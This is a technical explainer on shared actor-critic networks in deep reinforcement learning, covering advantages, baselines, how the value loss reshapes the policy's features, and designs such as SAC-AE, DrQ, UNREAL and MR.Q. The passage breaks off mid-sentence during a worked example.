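# Shared actor-critic networks and reward-predictive features inside the policy

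## Actors, critics and the network they may share

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect a numerical score called reward. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a screen image or a robot's joint angles, and picks an action. The environment then produces a reward and a new observation. The agent's policy is the rule that turns an observation into probabilities over the available actions, and training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and the network's adjustable numbers, its weights, determine the rule.

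Many of these agents also learn to predict how much reward is still to come. The actor chooses actions, the critic makes these predictions, and methods that use both are called actor-critic methods. The actor and critic can be separate networks or share most of one. If they share, the agent chooses actions using the same features it uses to predict reward. Whether reward prediction has then become part of what drives the agent is a difficult question that requires some definitions first.

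### A three-step episode

Suppose an agent in a small maze walks down a corridor on its first step and gets no reward. On its second step, it picks up a coin for a reward of 2. On its third, it goes through the left of two doors, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The right door would have given 12.

The return from a step is the sum of the rewards from that step on, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as R_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …, where the discount factor γ is at most 1. With γ = 0.9, the return is 10 at the doors, 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 at the coin, and 0 + 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 in the corridor.

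The value function gives the expected return from a state under the current policy. If the policy takes each door half the time, the value at the doors is 11, the average of 10 and 12. If it always went right, the value there would be 12. The critic is a learned estimate of this function. Suppose that partway through training it predicts 8 in the corridor, 10 at the coin and 11 at the doors.

| Step | What happens | Reward | Return | Critic's prediction | Return minus prediction |
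|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walks down the corridor | 0 | 9.9 | 8 | +1.9 |
| 2 | Picks up the coin | 2 | 11 | 10 | +1 |
| 3 | Takes the left door | 10 | 10 | 11 | −1 |

The last column estimates the advantage of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of the state and Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a there. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, describe the advantage as a measure of whether the action is better or worse than the policy's default behaviour. The left door gives a reward of 10 but has an advantage of −1 because the policy's average return is higher than 10.

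### Why train a critic at all?

An agent can learn without a critic. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the agent plays some episodes and then moves its weights in the direction ∇ log π(a|s) × R, which makes each action it took more likely in proportion to the return that followed. This direction is right on average, but single updates are very noisy, for reasons the two-door example shows.

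If the policy has one adjustable score per door and chooses each door with 50% probability, ∇ log π for the right door's score is +0.5 after a trip through the right door and −0.5 after a trip through the left. With raw returns, a right-door episode changes the score by 0.5 × 12 = +6 and a left-door episode changes it by −0.5 × 10 = −5. The average change is +0.5, which favours the better door, but it is hard to detect among individual changes at least ten times its size. Subtracting the critic's estimate of 11 from each return removes this noise without changing the average, because a right-door episode then gives 0.5 × 1 = +0.5 and a left-door episode gives −0.5 × −1 = +0.5.

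In real tasks, later steps add their own randomness and the critic is never exact, but the mechanism is the same. The subtracted quantity is called a baseline, and because it depends only on the state, subtracting it doesn't change the average update. According to Schulman and colleagues, using the true advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance.

The critic's predictions can also replace the part of the return that has not arrived yet. The training code takes the reward just received, adds the discounted prediction for the next state, and subtracts the prediction for the present one. In the corridor, this gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 8 = +1, compared with +1.9 from the full return. This estimate depends less on luck later in the episode, but it includes the critic's errors, which can therefore affect the actor's training even when the actor and critic share no weights. Generalized advantage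 estimation, the method of the 2015 paper, blends short and long estimates with a parameter λ. At λ = 1 it uses the whole return and is correct on average however poor the critic is. Lower values reduce the noise but add some bias.

The critic learns by ordinary regression. Its value loss is the squared difference between its prediction and the target, and training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss. In the corridor, for instance, the loss is (8 − 9.9)² = 3.61.

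### One network or two

A network of this kind has a torso and one or more heads. The torso (also called the encoder, trunk or representation) turns the observation into features, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. A head is the small final stage that turns features into an output. The policy head outputs action probabilities, and the value head outputs the predicted return as a single number.

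In a shared actor-critic network, the observation passes through one large torso, whose output feeds two small heads, one for the policy and one for the value estimate. ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) reconstructs a widely copied implementation of such an agent. Its version for Atari games has a four-layer torso that outputs 512 features, and each head is a single linear layer. A count of the parameters in that code gives about 1.7 million in the torso, 513 in the value head, and 2,052 in the policy head for a game with four actions, so the actor and critic share nearly all of the network.

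When the actor and critic use separate networks, each has its own torso and head, and they share only the observation. This takes roughly twice as many parameters as sharing a torso.

A shared torso with a stop-gradient works exactly like an ordinary shared network while the agent is playing, and differs only in training. Neural networks learn by passing an error backwards from the output towards the input and adjusting the weights along the way. A stop-gradient blocks that backward flow. If it is placed between the value head and the torso, the value head still learns to predict value from the torso's features, but its errors no longer change them. In *Phasic Policy Gradient*, Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) built a single-network agent that turns this block on and off. While the policy trains, the value error stops at the last shared layer, and in periodic extra phases it flows through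 the whole torso.

A shared network can also block the actor's gradients. In one agent from *Recurrent Off-policy Baselines for Memory-based Continuous Control* (2021), the shared memory module learns only from the critics' losses. The rationale is that the critics have to learn a value for every action, whereas the actor needs only the best one, so the critics' errors should give the module more to learn from. The actor therefore chooses actions using features shaped by reward prediction rather than by its own objective.

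An actor with a separate network can still learn features that predict reward. The standard version of Cobbe and colleagues' method uses two networks, but it also adds a value head to the actor's torso and periodically trains the torso through that head to predict returns, a process called value distillation. The agent doesn't use this head's output when it plays. The head serves only to improve the actor's features.

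### How the shared torso became common

Mnih and colleagues (2016) introduced A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which learned to play Atari games from the screen. Their equations give the policy and the value function separate parameters, but in practice they always shared some of them, typically by using one image-processing network with every layer in common except the outputs. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which limits how far one update can move the policy. It used A3C's network design for Atari, but separate policy and value networks for seven simulated robot tasks, where the input is a short list of numbers rather than an image. When the policy and value function share layers, PPO must combine their objectives in one loss, with a coefficient that sets how much the value error counts.

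The practice of sharing a network between actor and critic spread with the code. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describe sharing as standard, "especially when training directly from images", and then argue against it. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (September 2026) still calls a shared representation typical of actor-critic designs, though its own agent uses two networks.

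One reason to share a network is to save computation, since processing an image takes up most of it and a shared torso does this only once. The other is that the value loss gives the torso more to learn from. In a corridor where every action is about equally good, policy updates average out to nothing, but the value loss still trains the torso to predict the return. The resulting features may later be useful to the actor. For Cobbe and colleagues, the clear advantage of sharing is that features trained by one objective can help the other.

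### What the acting network sees

While an ordinary agent plays, the reward number never enters its network. The loop that ICLR Blog Track prints gives the network an observation, gets an action back, passes the action to the game, and stores the resulting reward in a list. With the usual Atari settings, eight copies of the game run for 128 steps each before any learning happens. Only then does the training code turn the 1,024 stored rewards into advantages and change the weights. The stored numbers are not even the game's points, because the code first reduces each one to +1, 0 or −1 according to its sign. (Observations can hold traces of reward, of course. Many Atari games print the score on the screen, and the network receives those pixels like any others.)

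*Deep Reinforcement Learning Boosted by External Knowledge* (2017) describes A3C's actor as having access to the state and the critic's advantage value but not to the reward. This slightly overstates the actor's access, because the advantage is not an input to the network and only scales the change to the weights afterwards.

Ringer's essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* compares training to dog breeding. A breeder keeps the dogs that happen to sit, and after some generations there is a dog that sits on command and has never had a biscuit. Ringer offers this in place of the common picture of a dog that sits because it likes biscuits. The analogy is imperfect, since gradient descent adjusts one network and does not choose among many, but it correctly places reward outside the agent, acting on its weights. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* proposes calling reward a "cognition-updater"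 for the same reason. Researchers still dispute whether this kind of training can produce an agent that wants reward.

Some agents, however, are deliberately given the reward as an input. Those in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) receive the current reward and their own previous action. They have to work out within a trial which option is rewarded, as a gambler does with unfamiliar slot machines, and they could not do this without seeing the rewards.

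A critic complicates the ordinary case, in which reward stays outside the network. The reward itself is still outside, but the value loss trains the network to forecast it at every step from the observation alone. In a shared network, the value head computes this forecast from the same features the policy head uses. The value head's output doesn't feed into the policy head, so an engineer could delete the value head after training and the agent would play exactly as before. But if training has shaped the shared torso to predict return, is reward prediction now part of how the agent chooses its actions?

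### Encoded, used, pursued

That depends on what "part of" means. Suppose an experienced waiter can guess the tip from the look of a table. If he serves everyone alike, the information is encoded in his head but doesn't affect his work. If he brings the bill faster to tables he expects to tip well, because those tend to be business lunches in a hurry, he uses the information, though he need not care about the money. He pursues the tip only if he does this in order to raise it. We can test this by changing how tips are determined. If the restaurant starts to pool them and he carries on as before, he was pursuing something else.

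The easiest claim to check about a network is that its features encode the return. A researcher can train a probe, a small model that tries to predict the return from the features, without changing the network. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the mutual information between features and return, which is how much knowing one narrows down the other. Both tests are easy to pass, with or without a critic, because the maze screen shows whether the agent has reached the doors, and any network that keeps enough of the screen to act on will also keep some information about the return.

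A reward-predictive feature is a unit or direction in the network whose activity predicts reward or return. To show that the policy uses such a feature, researchers have to alter it and see whether the agent's action changes. Even then, the feature may do more than predict reward. For example, a feature that detects the right-hand door helps the value head predict a return of 12 and also helps the policy head steer right. Erasing it changes the agent's choice, but perhaps only because the agent can no longer detect the door.

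Pursuing reward takes more than predicting it. The value loss depends on how accurate a prediction is, not how high, so a correct prediction of 0 in a hopeless position minimises it as well as a correct prediction of 12. A state's value also does not rank the actions available there. At the two doors the critic outputs 11, which does not indicate whether left or right is better. To choose using state values, an agent would have to work out where each door leads, estimate the value of each outcome and compare them. The standard policy head has no built-in step for this. Training might still produce something like it inside the torso, but a probe that reads 11 off the features would not show whether it had.

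## How the value loss changes the features the policy reads

In a shared actor-critic network, each training step changes the torso both to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and to make the predicted return more accurate. Because the policy head reads the same features as the value head, the changes from the value loss also affect how the agent acts. Their immediate effect depends on how the two heads use the features, and hardly at all on whether the agent's latest action was good.

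### One loss, three sets of weights

Written as a loss to minimise, the combined objective that Schulman and colleagues use for a shared PPO network is

L = L_policy + c_v · L_value − c_e · H

The policy term L_policy falls as actions with positive advantages become more likely and actions with negative advantages become less likely. L_value is the squared error of the predicted return. H is the policy's entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability evenly over the actions. Subtracting it from the loss encourages the agent to keep trying different actions. The coefficients c_v and c_e weight the value and entropy terms. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also trains a strategy-game agent with policy, value and entropy terms, although its value term is not a squared error.

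Terekhov and Gulcehre (2024), in *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, write the usual shared network in two lines. If f(s) stands for the torso's features in state s, then

π(·|s) = softmax(W_a f(s) + b_a)

V(s) = W_c f(s) + b_c

The softmax turns one score per action, called a logit, into probabilities. W_a and b_a make up the policy head, and W_c and b_c the value head. A weight receives a gradient from a term only if changing the weight would change that term, so the joint loss divides up like this:

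- The policy head learns from the policy and entropy terms.
- The value head learns from the value term alone.
- The torso learns from all three.

Take a single step in which the agent was in state s, chose action a and went on to collect a return R. Leaving out entropy, and using half the squared error as the value loss, training moves the torso's weights in the direction

Â · ∇log π(a|s) + c_v · (R − V(s)) · ∇V(s)

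where Â is the estimated advantage. The first part makes action a more or less likely, depending on its advantage. The second part raises or lowers the prediction for the state. It doesn't mention a, and the action affects it only through the return that followed.

*Randomized Advantage Transformation (RAT)* (2026) illustrates this difference. The method computes policy updates by transforming the advantages of a batch of samples. The value loss has no advantages to transform, so for shared networks the method introduces a "pseudo advantage", such as 1 for every sample.

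The formula above is exact for PPO's first update on a fresh batch. *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (Bhujel, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPO's clipped policy term has the same gradient as the simple advantage-weighted one while the policy is still the one that collected the data. PPO then makes several more passes over the batch. Once an action's probability has moved far enough in the direction its advantage favours (a change of 20% is a common limit), clipping removes the policy gradient for that sample. The value term in Schulman and colleagues' loss has no such limit and keeps changing the torso.

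### Two routes from the critic to the actor

In the two-door example, subtracting the critic's estimate as a baseline left the average policy update unchanged. *Boundary Control of a Modified Timoshenko-Ehrenfest Beam via Reduced-Order Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general lemma that, for any function b(s) that does not depend on the action, the average of ∇log π(a|s) · b(s) over the policy's own actions is zero. This is because weighting each ∇log π(a|s) by the action's probability gives ∇π(a|s), and these terms add up to the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1. Even a very inaccurate critic therefore adds noise but no bias to the policy update when used as a baseline.

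The result also holds for a shared network, as long as the code applies a stop-gradient to each advantage so that it is treated as a fixed number. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a common bug in which the code omits the stop-gradient. Gradients from the policy loss then flow into the value estimate, and the baseline becomes an unintended part of the actor's objective.

A baseline can still distort individual updates. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) examines a policy that trains in several environments with a single shared value estimate. If one environment gives much higher rewards than another, the estimate is too low for the first, where even a poor action looks better than expected, and too high for the second, where a good action can look worse than expected. These errors cancel in the expected gradient, but they can still slow or misdirect learning.

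The value gradient in the torso doesn't cancel like this. Its average is c_v times the average of (R − V)·∇V, which is generally nonzero until the critic has become accurate. Because it is the gradient of prediction accuracy, adding it to the policy gradient gives a direction that is no longer the gradient of expected reward. Bista accordingly calls the combined loss "an engineering object, not a single clean theoretical objective".

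Theoretical analyses often avoid the problem by assuming that the actor and critic are separate networks. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) gives them separate parameters, so the critic's errors can affect the actor only through the advantage estimates. A guarantee proved under that assumption does not automatically apply to a shared torso, where the value loss also changes the features the policy reads.

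### A network with one feature

A very small network illustrates the second route. Its torso has a single weight, w = 0.5, and computes one feature, h = w·x. The observation is x = 1, so h = 0.5. The value head multiplies the feature by u = 1 and predicts a return of 0.5. The policy has two actions, with logits +h and −h, so the softmax gives the first action a probability of 0.731.

The agent acts and gets a return of 2. With half the squared error as the loss and a value coefficient of 0.5, the value gradient for w is

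c_v · (V − R) · u · x = 0.5 × (0.5 − 2) × 1 × 1 = −0.75

With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent moves w from 0.5 to 0.575. This raises the feature, which raises the first action's probability from 0.731 to 0.760. The value head's weight also changes, from 1 to 1.0375, but this doesn't affect the action.

This calculation does not credit the first action. If the agent had taken the second action and the return had still been 2, the value step would have been the same.

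Now suppose that both actions always return 2, so the advantage is 1.5 for both. The policy gradient alone would move w by +0.081 after the first action and by −0.219 after the second. Since the agent takes the first action 73.1% of the time, these moves average exactly zero, as the baseline lemma implies. The value step adds 0.075 to w every time, so on average the first action becomes more likely even though it is no better than the second.

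The first action can become more likely even when it is worse. If it returns 1.9 and the second returns 2.1, the policy gradient lowers w slightly on average, because the difference between the actions is small compared with the critic's error. The average combined step still raises w to 0.565 and the first action's probability to 0.756.

Changing the heads changes the result, with the same observation and the same return of 2:

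| Value head | Logits | w after one value step | First action's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 1 | +h and −h | 0.575 | 0.731 → 0.760 |
| u = −1 | +h and −h | 0.375 | 0.731 → 0.679 |
| u = 1 | +h and +h | 0.575 | 0.5 → 0.5 |

With u = −1 the network initially predicts −0.5. The prediction is again too low, but raising it now means lowering h, which makes the first action less likely. The immediate effect on behaviour therefore depends on how the policy head's weights relate to the value head's. In a larger network whose features could all move freely, one value step would change each action's logit in proportion to (R − V) times the dot product of that action's weights with the value head's weights. When the return exceeds the prediction, the logits of actions whose weights resemble the value head's would rise, regardless of which action the agent had just taken. Early in training this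 resemblance is largely accidental, because the heads start with random weights.

The change in w also affects other states, even ones the agent did not visit in the batch. For an observation with x = −1, the feature goes from −0.5 to −0.575, and the first action's probability falls from 0.269 to 0.240.

These effects can be temporary. As the prediction approaches the true return, the value gradient shrinks, and the policy gradient can correct the mistake. If the second action is better, the policy head may reverse the signs of its logit weights. The larger feature then makes the better action more likely, so the value loss has helped by strengthening a feature the policy head uses. If the logit weights could not change, it would be harder to satisfy both losses, because h would have to become negative to favour the second action and the value head's weight would have to change sign to keep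 predicting 2. A torso with hundreds of features makes this conflict easier to avoid, since the actor and critic can rely on different ones.

### Changes that never reach the action

In the table's last row, the feature grows but behaviour stays exactly the same, because action probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The softmax gives action a the probability e^(z_a) divided by the sum of e^(z_b) over all actions b, where z_a is the logit of a. Adding the same amount c to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by e^c, which cancels.

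A feature that stands for "things are going well here" could therefore become very strong in the torso, predict the return almost perfectly, and raise all the logits equally without changing any decisions. The Atari network described earlier has 512 features, and in a game with four actions its policy depends on three differences between logits. The features can therefore change along at least 509 independent directions with no immediate effect on the agent's choices. If the value head reads from one of these directions, the network encodes the return, but the policy doesn't use it. Later training can make the policy use it by giving the feature different weights for different actions.

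The critic's prediction does not show the policy head which action is best, because a state's value is an average over the actions there, V(s) = Σ π(a|s)·Q(s, a). The critic's output of 11 in the earlier example, for instance, did not rank the two doors. The average can also hide differences between states. Suppose two mazes differ only in the rewards behind their doors. In the first, the left door gives 10 and the right door gives 12, and in the second the rewards are swapped. Under a policy that takes each door half the time, both states have a value of 11. If the torso produced identical features for the two mazes, the critic could still predict perfectly, but the actor could not choose the better door in both. Under the best policy both values would be 12, so distinguishing the mazes would still not reduce the value loss.

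The critic can also need details that the actor doesn't. If one corridor ends with a coin worth 2 and another with a coin worth 20, and walking forward is always right in both, the actor can treat the corridors alike, but the critic has to distinguish them. The torso can therefore learn to keep some details that only the actor needs and others that only the critic needs. Some details matter to both. In most mazes, for example, the position of the doors affects both the expected return and the best move.

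Some critics instead predict a return for every action, and their training signal can be much closer to the actor's. In *CASA*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2021) built an agent whose policy is a softmax over its estimates of each action's advantage. In this design, the gradient for fitting the action values equals the policy gradient plus an entropy bonus.

### What makes the value gradient strong or weak

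The simplest way to control how much the value loss changes the torso is to adjust the value coefficient, c_v. Setting c_v to zero gives the torso no value gradient, and doubling c_v doubles that gradient. Coefficients from different papers are not always comparable, because Schulman and colleagues use the full squared error, while *Beyond Softmax* (2025) and Bista use half of it. With the same coefficient, the full squared error produces twice the gradient. In the one-feature network, it would have moved w to 0.65 instead of 0.575.

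Reward scale has a stronger effect. Suppose an engineer multiplies every reward by k, and the value head's weights have grown by k to match. The prediction error is then k times larger, and so is the factor by which the value head passes the error back to the torso. The torso's value gradient grows by k squared. With k = 10 the small network has u = 10, a prediction of 5 and a return of 20, and the gradient for w is

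0.5 × (5 − 20) × 10 × 1 = −75

This is a hundred times the original −0.75. One step of plain gradient descent would move w to 8 and the first action's probability to almost 1. PPO's clipping wouldn't prevent this because it only limits the policy term.

The policy gradient, meanwhile, may not change. Many implementations, including the one in *Beyond Softmax*, normalise the advantages in each small batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, which removes k. Measuring a game's score in different units can therefore change which loss mainly trains the torso, even though the best way to play stays the same.

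In practice the optimiser softens the jump. Adam, a common choice, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. This keeps the steps moderate, but the value term accounts for nearly all of each step. Limiting the length of the whole gradient has a similar effect. Suppose the policy gradient has a length of 0.3, the value gradient is perpendicular to it with a length of 30, and the code scales the total down to a length of 0.5. The policy gradient is then scaled down to a length of about 0.005.

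Engineers can control the scale in several ways. One is the Atari practice of reducing each reward to its sign. Terekhov and Gulcehre use PopArt, which tracks the mean and variance of the value targets and adjusts the critic to them. They also adjust c_v during training to keep the ratio between the lengths of the actor's and critic's gradients roughly constant, though they found that this mattered less in the environments they tested. The Generals.io agent uses a categorical value loss, which trains the critic to assign probabilities to ranges of return. The error for each range is a difference between two probabilities, so large returns don't by themselves produce large errors.

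The effect of the value loss also depends on how often rewards arrive. If an agent has never found a reward, every return is 0, the critic soon predicts 0, and the value gradient almost disappears. But normalisation turns two advantages of +0.001 and −0.001 into +1 and −1, so the policy term continues at full strength on what is mostly noise.

The first reward reverses this balance. With a discount factor of 0.99, the state fifty steps before a reward of 1 has a return of about 0.6, and the critic has underestimated every state from there to the reward. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) shows that a linear value head's gradient is 2(V − R)·h, where h is now the whole list of features, so states with similar features and errors of the same sign produce gradients that point in similar directions and tend to add up. In a critic trained for a language model, gradients within a response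 remained closely aligned throughout training.

When rewards are frequent, the critic's prediction errors provide a useful training signal from the start. This signal may last a long time, because the critic's target is the value of the current policy, which changes whenever the actor improves. The value gradient can therefore persist until the policy has settled.

### How often do the two gradients conflict?

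Researchers usually measure conflict between two gradients by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. The combined step can still improve the policy when the cosine is negative, because the gradients' lengths matter too. For a small step, the policy objective gets worse only if the cosine times the ratio of lengths (the weighted value gradient divided by the policy gradient) is below −1. At a cosine of −0.2, the value gradient would have to be more than five times as long as the policy gradient. In the one-feature network with returns of 1.9 and 2.1, the cosine is −1 and the value gradient is about nine times as long, which is why the worse action gained.

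*State-Dependent Objective Coordination for End-to-End Balance and Navigation* (2026) shows how much the relative lengths of two gradients can vary, though it compares a policy's balancing and navigation objectives rather than an actor and a critic. The cosine between the two gradients averaged 0.211 and was negative in 30.4% of updates. That share hardly depended on how far the machine was tilted, but the ratio of lengths did. The balance gradient was on average 36.4 times as long as the navigation gradient when the tilt was small, and only 1.2 to 1.3 times as long at larger tilts. At a ratio of 36.4, a cosine of −0.03 is enough for the balance gradient to override the navigation gradient.

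Direct measurements between actors and critics are scarcer and inconsistent. Xiao and colleagues tracked the cosine between the policy gradient and the gradient for fitting action values in Atari agents with a shared torso, and found that it was mostly positive throughout training. This is evidence against the idea that the two objectives constantly conflict. But PPO has no action-value output, so they had to add one. They tried several ways of building it on *Breakout* and *Qbert*, and alignment was better when a stop-gradient kept the action-value loss from training the state-value estimate. That fits the argument from the two mazes, but neither result shows how often an ordinary state-value loss conflicts with the policy.

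In a more recent experiment, Kachaev, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2025) found severe interference. *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* describes agents trained on simulated robot tasks with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, as the torso. The experiment compared separate transformers for the actor and critic, a shared transformer trained on both losses, and a shared transformer trained only on the actor's loss. The agent learned stably with separate transformers and about as well with the shared one trained only on the actor's loss. When the shared transformer was trained on both losses, performance collapsed, and on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the gradients became extremely large.

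Kachaev and colleagues attribute the collapse to conflicting objectives, which is plausible but not established. They measured the gradients' lengths but not the angle between them, with three runs per agent. Exploding gradients could also come from the critic alone, because its training targets depend on its own predictions, which can shift with each change to the torso. Agents in which only the critic trains the torso already exist, and testing one would help separate the two explanations.

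The experiment also used TD3 rather than PPO. TD3's critic predicts the return for a particular action, and its actor learns by adjusting the action to raise that prediction. The actor's gradient passes through the critic before it reaches the torso, so the critic still influences the torso when its own loss is blocked. The result supports blocking one source of instability, but it doesn't show that features learned without any return prediction would have been enough.

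Sharing a network forces compromises in training even when the policy and value gradients don't oppose each other. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that both objectives must use the same batch size and number of passes over the data, and that their gradients may differ in scale as well as direction. The gradients can also differ in how noisy they are, which is one argument for separate networks.

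Designers still disagree about whether the value gradient should train the shared torso. *ADAPT* (2026), a navigation system that works from sound and depth images, shares one large torso to avoid running it twice but blocks the value gradient from reaching it. The paper gives interference as the reason, particularly while the critic is still adapting to the scale of the returns. Errors of the same sign are also most likely to add up during that period. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) instead lets the critic's loss train the whole torso of its Atari agents. Its critic predicts the difference in value between two states, so a return level common to both cancels out. The torso no longer has to change just because all the returns are higher than the critic expected, but it still learns features that distinguish more valuable states from less valuable ones, and the policy head reads those features.

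## Agents whose features are built mainly by predicting reward

One way to resolve the competition between the policy and value losses is to train the features mainly by predicting reward or return. The actor then chooses actions using features that its own loss did little or nothing to shape, even if the actor and critic count as separate networks. These designs differ in what else trains the features and in whether the agent consults its predictions again before acting.

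### Soft actor-critic from images

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a method for tasks with continuous actions, such as the forces at a robot's joints. Its critic predicts Q(s, a), the return expected after a particular action, and training moves the policy towards

π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

so that actions with higher predicted returns become more likely. A lower temperature α makes the preference stronger. With α = 1, predicted returns of 10 and 12 for the two doors in the earlier maze would give the right door a probability of 88%. (SAC also adds an entropy bonus to the return, which this example ignores.)

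SAC performs poorly when it learns from images. Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* that on a simulated walking task, SAC scored 974 out of a possible 1,000 when it received the body's internal state and 33 when it received camera images. Their agent, SAC-AE, adds an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers and learns by rebuilding the image from them. The actor and critic share four convolutional layers that process the image. Each then has its own layer that reduces the result to 50 features, followed by its own policy or value layers.

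A training update uses 128 stored steps and has three parts:

1. The critic compares its predicted return with a target. Suppose it predicts 48 for a step that brought a reward of 1, and a slowly changing copy of the critic predicts 50 for the next state. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5 and the squared error is 6.25. This error trains the critic's own layers and the shared convolutions.
2. A decoder tries to rebuild the image from the critic's 50 features. Its error also trains the shared convolutions.
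3. On every second update, the actor changes its policy to favour actions that the critic scores highly. This trains the actor's own layers, including the one that produces its 50 features, but a stop-gradient protects the convolutions.

The stop-gradient is there because the actor's loss contains the critic's scores, which the critic computes from the shared layers. Without it, the actor's gradient could change these layers and therefore the scores. A step could then reduce the actor's loss by changing the scores to favor the actor's current actions, without improving the actions.

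Yarats and colleagues also tried letting both the actor's and the critic's gradients train the autoencoder. Learning became unstable, and the agent did worse than one whose features came from image reconstruction alone. This was partly because this autoencoder added random noise to its features. But in a separate comparison, blocking only the actor's gradient improved the scores considerably.

In the transformer experiment described earlier, Kachaev and colleagues restored stable learning by blocking the critic's gradient instead. This suggests that the trouble comes from training one torso on both losses at once, at least when the critic scores individual actions. But the two experiments used different algorithms and networks, so the comparison is loose.

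Yarats and colleagues argue that the critic alone can teach the shared layers everything the actor needs, because SAC's ideal policy follows directly from Q. The argument wouldn't work for PPO, whose critic can assign the same value to both of the earlier mazes with swapped rewards. SAC's critic must assign them different Q-values, because the left door returns 10 in one maze and 12 in the other.

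### Return prediction without reconstruction

In SAC-AE, the critic and the autoencoder both train the convolutions, and the autoencoder strongly affects what the features contain. Yarats and colleagues fitted a linear map from the image features of a simulated running robot to the positions and speeds of its body. The map worked well for SAC-AE but much less well for plain SAC. Without reconstruction, the network had either dropped some of this information or kept it in a form that was harder to extract.

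An agent can still do well without reconstruction. *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus, 2020) introduced DrQ, which keeps SAC-AE's architecture but removes the decoder, so only the critic's loss trains the shared convolutions. Before each training step, DrQ shifts the stored images by up to four pixels in a random direction and averages the critic's targets and errors over two shifted copies. A small shift hardly affects what the robot should do, so the critic has to predict about the same return for both copies and can't rely on memorising exact images.

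DrQ had a higher average score than SAC-AE on all six tasks in a standard comparison, after both 100,000 and 500,000 steps. On the task of swinging up a pole on a cart, DrQ scored 759 and SAC-AE 276 after 100,000 steps, and 868 and 730 after 500,000. Return prediction can therefore build good enough image features, although the image shifts provide some information that the rewards don't. Without the shifts, SAC's scores fell as the image encoder grew from 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters, which Kostrikov and colleagues interpret as overfitting.

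Later agents have reused this design. *CCLF* (2022), for example, also stops the actor's gradient at the shared convolutions. It trains those layers with the critic's loss and a contrastive loss, which teaches the network to match altered copies of the same image.

### Predicting the next reward

The critic's target combines rewards from many future steps. A simpler task is to predict only the next reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) describes UNREAL, an agent that adds this task to A3C. A small extra network receives three consecutive frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. This network shares the actor's convolutional layers, so its prediction errors also train those layers. The agent uses the predictions only for this training.

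When rewards are rare, the network learns little from this task unless the training code chooses the examples carefully. If one step in fifty brings a reward, a predictor that always predicts zero is right 98% of the time. UNREAL stores its latest 2,000 steps and draws half of the training sequences from those that end in a reward. Always predicting zero is then right only half the time, so the network has to learn to recognize the frames that precede a reward.

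The same sampling would make a critic's value estimates far higher than the reward the agent actually gets. The reward predictor can safely overestimate how common rewards are, because its output isn't used to compute advantages.

UNREAL also learns which actions would most change each region of the screen, and it trains the critic again on stored sequences. With these two additions and reward prediction, the mean score on 13 tasks in Labyrinth, a collection of three-dimensional mazes and games, rose from 54% to 87% of an expert human's score, and the median rose from 45% to 92%. The paper describes the mean as more than doubling, but only the median did. These figures come from the three best of 50 training settings. Each addition helped, so reward prediction explains only part of the gain.

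Image reconstruction helped A3C much less than it had helped SAC. On three Labyrinth tasks, it sped up early learning but lowered the final scores. Jaderberg and colleagues suspect that it made the network focus too much on irrelevant parts of the scene, since rewarding objects are rarely in view. That is plausible for mazes with shimmering walls, whereas in the robot tasks the image consists largely of the robot. But distraction may not fully explain the difference, because SAC-AE also performed well when Yarats and colleagues added coloured balls bouncing behind the robot.

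UNREAL's memory module also receives the latest reward and the previous action as inputs, along with the image features. Decoding recent reward from this module with a probe would therefore not show that the network had learned to predict reward.

### Learning reward and dynamics first

*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) presents MR.Q, an agent that trains its features separately from its policy and value function. One encoder turns the observation into state features. A second encoder combines these with an action to produce state-action features, from which a linear layer predicts the reward, the next state's features and whether the episode ends. The errors in these three predictions train both encoders.

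The policy takes the state features as input, and the value function takes the state-action features, but neither one's loss updates the encoders. MR.Q also trains the encoders in bursts and keeps them fixed in between, so that the policy and value function have stable inputs.

No return appears in the encoders' loss, but predictions of the next reward and the next state together determine the return. Suppose that in the three-step maze the network has one feature each for the corridor, the coin and the doors. A linear layer can learn that they bring average rewards of 0, 2 and 11, and that each leads to the next. Chaining these predictions gives the corridor a value of

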